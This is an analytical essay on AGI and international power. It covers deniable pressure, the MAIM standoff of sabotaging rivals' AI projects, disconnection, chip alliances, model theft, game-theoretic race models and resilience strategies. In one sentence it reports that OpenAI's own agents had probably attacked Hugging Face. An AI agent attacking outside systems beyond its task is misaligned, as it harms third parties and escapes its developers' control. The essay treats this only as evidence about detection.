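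Better decisions matter less when the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. Germany beat France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. AGI might have identified that plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed. AGI might also have blind spots, as today's AI does, and an enemy would look for them.

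Weisiger gives three reasons why greater speed would not be decisive either:

- Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and a single one that gets through can do intolerable damage. He expects them to keep direct challenges to a nuclear state's core interests "off the table".
- Every innovation provokes a counter-innovation. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and nets. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other's main target, so the leading state would have to keep replacing its equipment, and its factories would limit what AGI could do for it.
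- People resist. The United States had far stronger forces than its enemies in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. If people suspect that a message is AGI propaganda, it may harden their resistance.

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are weaker evidence against digital dominance than against conquest, because a state that dominates by digital means only has to win the disputes it cares about and doesn't have to govern anybody.

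Weisiger concedes that most countries have no nuclear weapons and that great powers also quarrel over less important issues than their core interests. A leading state could therefore apply pressure gradually and deniably, so that no single step justifies a nuclear threat. Schelling called this salami tactics. Russia interfered in the 2016 American election and Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, but no president threatened nuclear war over either. In 2018 the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant" non-nuclear attack on infrastructure. That might include a national blackout, but it would not include a slanted AI assistant or a few delayed bank payments.

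Suppose a rival would risk nuclear war to avoid losing a fifth of its national income, and the leading state makes a series of demands, each of which costs the rival 2 percent of its remaining income. (Both figures are invented.) No single demand is worth a war, but after twelve of them the rival has lost more than 21 percent of its original income.

This strategy is slow. If each demand takes six months, the twelve take six years, and the leading state may not stay ahead that long. The rival can also add up its losses, announce that it will treat the next demand as part of a pattern, or answer with small attacks of its own. And the pressure can't stay deniable once the leading state makes demands. So gradual pressure could work against a nuclear power, but mainly one with little prospect of catching up.

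### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A rival that doubts it could resist a finished AGI may try to stop the leading state from finishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to produce a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids aggressively for sole control of superintelligence would have to assume that its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals would have a motive whether or not the state could control what it built, because a controlled superintelligence would leave them at its owner's mercy and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this standoff, without any treaty.

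They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on the developers.
2. Covert sabotage that spoils the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Data centres are much more vulnerable than hidden missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

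One objection is that a rival may not be able to detect a dangerous project. The decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which satellites can't photograph. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence agency could easily misjudge what a laboratory's AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that rivals could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. To protect secrets, AI inspectors might examine a laboratory's code and report only whether it was keeping its commitments. This would help a great deal, but Hendrycks and colleagues admit the technology is speculative.

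Rivals would struggle to decide when to attack, because nobody has agreed on the point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify it. A rival that attacks early may start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product, but if it waits, the leader's AI may already be defending its own data centres, or the leader may have hidden copies elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that large data centres take years to build, so rivals could sabotage one during construction or threaten other targets long before it opened. This is a good answer for a project that needs a huge new facility, but a poor one if AI starts speeding up AI research in existing data centres.

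The third objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, whereas a state leading in AI probably would.

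To limit this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles. These aims partly conflict. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but developers may blame a bug when their training run fails, and sabotage that nobody recognises doesn't deter anyone. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes the same problem for the defender, who can't easily deter covert attacks by threatening to retaliate if it may not know who was responsible.

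Sabotage is probably better at delaying a leading state than at stopping it. A delay could still matter a lot, since a rival six months behind needs to delay the leader by only six months to catch up. But the leader would have strong reason to sabotage the rival's programme in return, probably with better AI.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the MAIM proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr proposes an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favouring mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Mueller and David Frelinger have proposed another alternative that also relies on resilience.

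### Disconnecting from shared networks

Weisiger thinks cyberattack is where AGI is most likely to do much better than people. But he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because it would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. He adds that Russia has every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but hasn't disabled Ukrainian society. Air gaps do sometimes fail, as when Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges even though their control system was isolated.

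Isolating a country from the global internet costs much more than isolating a power station. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran cut off nearly all of its people for several days and said it was guarding against Israeli cyberattacks. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in a 2016 study for Facebook that a highly connected country loses $23.6 million a day for every ten million people when its internet is down. For a country of 100 million, that is $236 million a day, or about $86 billion a year. The loss would be smaller if the country's internal networks kept running, but only a country that had prepared could be sure they would. An unprepared country might discover during the crisis that its hospitals' software needed a server abroad. China has spent more than two decades building its own versions of foreign services, and Russia passed a law in 2019 intended to make its network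 able to run by itself.

Staying disconnected might also mean doing without the leading state's AI. If this cut a rival's growth from 5 percent a year to 3 percent (invented figures), its economy would be about a sixth smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The leading state might welcome that, since the rival would be protected from digital control but further behind.

A smaller country may be safer with more foreign connections. In 2022 Ukraine moved much of its government's data to cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles couldn't reach it. This worked because friendly countries hosted the servers.

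### Finding allies

No country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself, so even a leading state could depend on others. If the United States led, it would still need the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print these chips, and the factories of Taiwan's TSMC. The Netherlands or Taiwan could do serious damage by withholding supplies, so the United States would have to keep both on its side.

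A supplier would have to cut off the leading state before it had enough chips, because those already in its data centres would keep working. The supplier would also lose its biggest customers and perhaps American military protection. ASML's machines contain American parts, which the United States could withhold in retaliation. At present the suppliers are mostly helping the United States. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined its restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. They would probably change sides only if the leading state began to coerce them as well, and it could keep their support by treating them better than it treated its rivals.

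Countries without a chokepoint could pool their money and computing power to build their own AI. They would have to share secrets and decide who controlled the result, and the leading state could offer each member a separate deal. Poorer members would be especially tempted to accept because they need foreign AI soonest.

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an alliance that would include the leader. They think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI, because military and civilian systems can be almost identical and checking them would expose military and commercial secrets. Their alliance, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, would instead enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

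The cartel would offer limited protection against digital dominance because much of the technology involved is civilian. A state can cut off a customer through an ordinary cloud service or influence voters through a popular AI assistant, and neither product would have to be classified as military technology.

### Copying or stealing the technology

A rival that caught up would not need most of the other responses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI spreads too quickly for any lead to last, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. But according to Stanford's figures, the gap had stopped shrinking by March 2026. These comparisons also cover only released models, and a state that expected AGI to bring dominance would probably keep it secret.

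The rival would then have to steal the AGI. Klaus Fuchs passed designs for the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union while working as a physicist on the American project, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. A rival would likewise need spies inside the AGI project before the leading state tightened security, and an AGI that watched for unusual behaviour might find them.

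A rival can copy a stolen model much faster than it could build a bomb from stolen plans, but it still needs chips to run the model. If the leading state has five times as many chips, as the United States did compared with China in May 2025, it can run five copies of the same AI for each one the rival runs. The stolen model also starts to go out of date immediately unless the rival can improve it.

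The leading state could let a rival steal a faulty version of its AGI. In the early 1980s the CIA fed flawed technology to Soviet agents who were stealing Western designs, according to Gus Weiss, an American official who worked on the scheme. So a rival would have to test a stolen AGI carefully before trusting it with anything important.

If copying is easy, states have less reason to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice with a payoff A for the country that gets AGI first and a payoff B for the other country, which adopts it later, so the reward for coming first is A − B. In an invented example, A is 100, B is 30, and cutting corners on safety raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points but adds 15 points of expected harm. Cutting corners then gains the country 0.3 × 70 = 21 points,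 more than the 15 points of harm. If easier copying raises B to 80, the gain falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, and the country does better by being careful.

### How belief alone could start a conflict

Governments have to decide how to respond before they know what AGI can do. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq largely because its leaders wrongly believed that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and an active nuclear weapons programme.

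In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to show how expecting a "wonder weapon" affects the choice between cooperation and sabotage. His first model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. This table illustrates his result with invented payoffs, listing the American payoff first.

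| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **United States sabotages** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 8 points from sabotage and 6 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 3 points from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is 2 points better in both cases, so an agreement that reliably penalized it by more than 2 points could prevent it.

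Now suppose both governments expect AGI to produce a wonder weapon, which a country will get first if it sabotages the other and isn't sabotaged itself. The saboteur's payoff rises from 8 to 20, and the victim's falls from 1 to −10. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now gains 14 points instead of 2, so the penalty for breaking an agreement must be above 14. The victim must also be able to impose that penalty on a state with a wonder weapon, which may be impossible.

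This can happen even if the wonder weapon doesn't exist. Each government chooses based on the payoffs it expects, so a false belief about the weapon changes its choice as much as a true one.

Root also finds that repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes make the competition worse. But shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, could make it worthwhile to cooperate on preventing the technology's spread.

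His starting assumption may be too pessimistic. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nuclear deterrence is closer to a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, because neither can attack safely. If likely retaliation cut the saboteur's payoff in the table from 8 to 5, each country would do better to cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same. But the same 12-point wonder weapon would raise that 5 to 17, making sabotage the better choice again.

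RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises give some idea of how people might reason in such a crisis. In each of the six runs that Predd and colleagues describe, participants advised the American president under a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

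The participants had to judge whether either claim was believable. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They disagreed about how a Chinese lead would harm the United States. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a case for giving AI companies access to classified data.

The more participants believed in a first-mover advantage, the more seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The exercises had no real consequences, so they only suggest what officials would do. But participants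 did reach opposite recommendations from the same intelligence because they had different beliefs about AGI.

A state might therefore attack because it believes a rival is gaining a decisive advantage, even if such an advantage is impossible. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The leading state makes such a strike more likely if it openly says it wants dominance. An American congressional commission has recommended a Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait for the results.

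### Resilience instead of racing

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They recommend making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that fewer surprises require an immediate response.

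The term "ride out" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s American leaders feared a surprise attack that would destroy their bombers, so they felt pressure to act quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s both superpowers had forces that could "ride out" an attack and still retaliate, which gave their leaders more time to think. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Frelinger calls time "an asset" and says the change made the system more forgiving of mistakes. Mueller compares the AI race to a boat in rapids, where the crew has limited control over its speed and surviving is a large part of the task.

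Resilience could help rivals even more than the leader. A country with spare transformers, tested backups and manual controls is harder to coerce, whether or not anyone builds AGI. It also has less reason to sabotage another country's AI out of fear. Another RAND paper argues that if AI incidents become more common, the ability to manage them could give a country a competitive advantage.

The strategy's main weakness is that resilience takes years to build. If AGI led to superintelligence in a few months, most of the old waterworks and substations would still be in place. Resilience on one side can also frighten the other. Nuclear crises became less tense because both sides could retaliate, but defences that protected only one side's cities might have made them worse. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, partly for this reason.

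Hendrycks and colleagues cite that agreement as a precedent for states agreeing not to harden their largest data centres, since MAIM works only if each side can still disable the other's AI. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry more resilient, which could weaken the threat of such an attack. Keeping data centres vulnerable is the safer policy if a decisive lead is possible, because it protects everyone except the leader. Otherwise, it mainly gives frightened governments something to attack.
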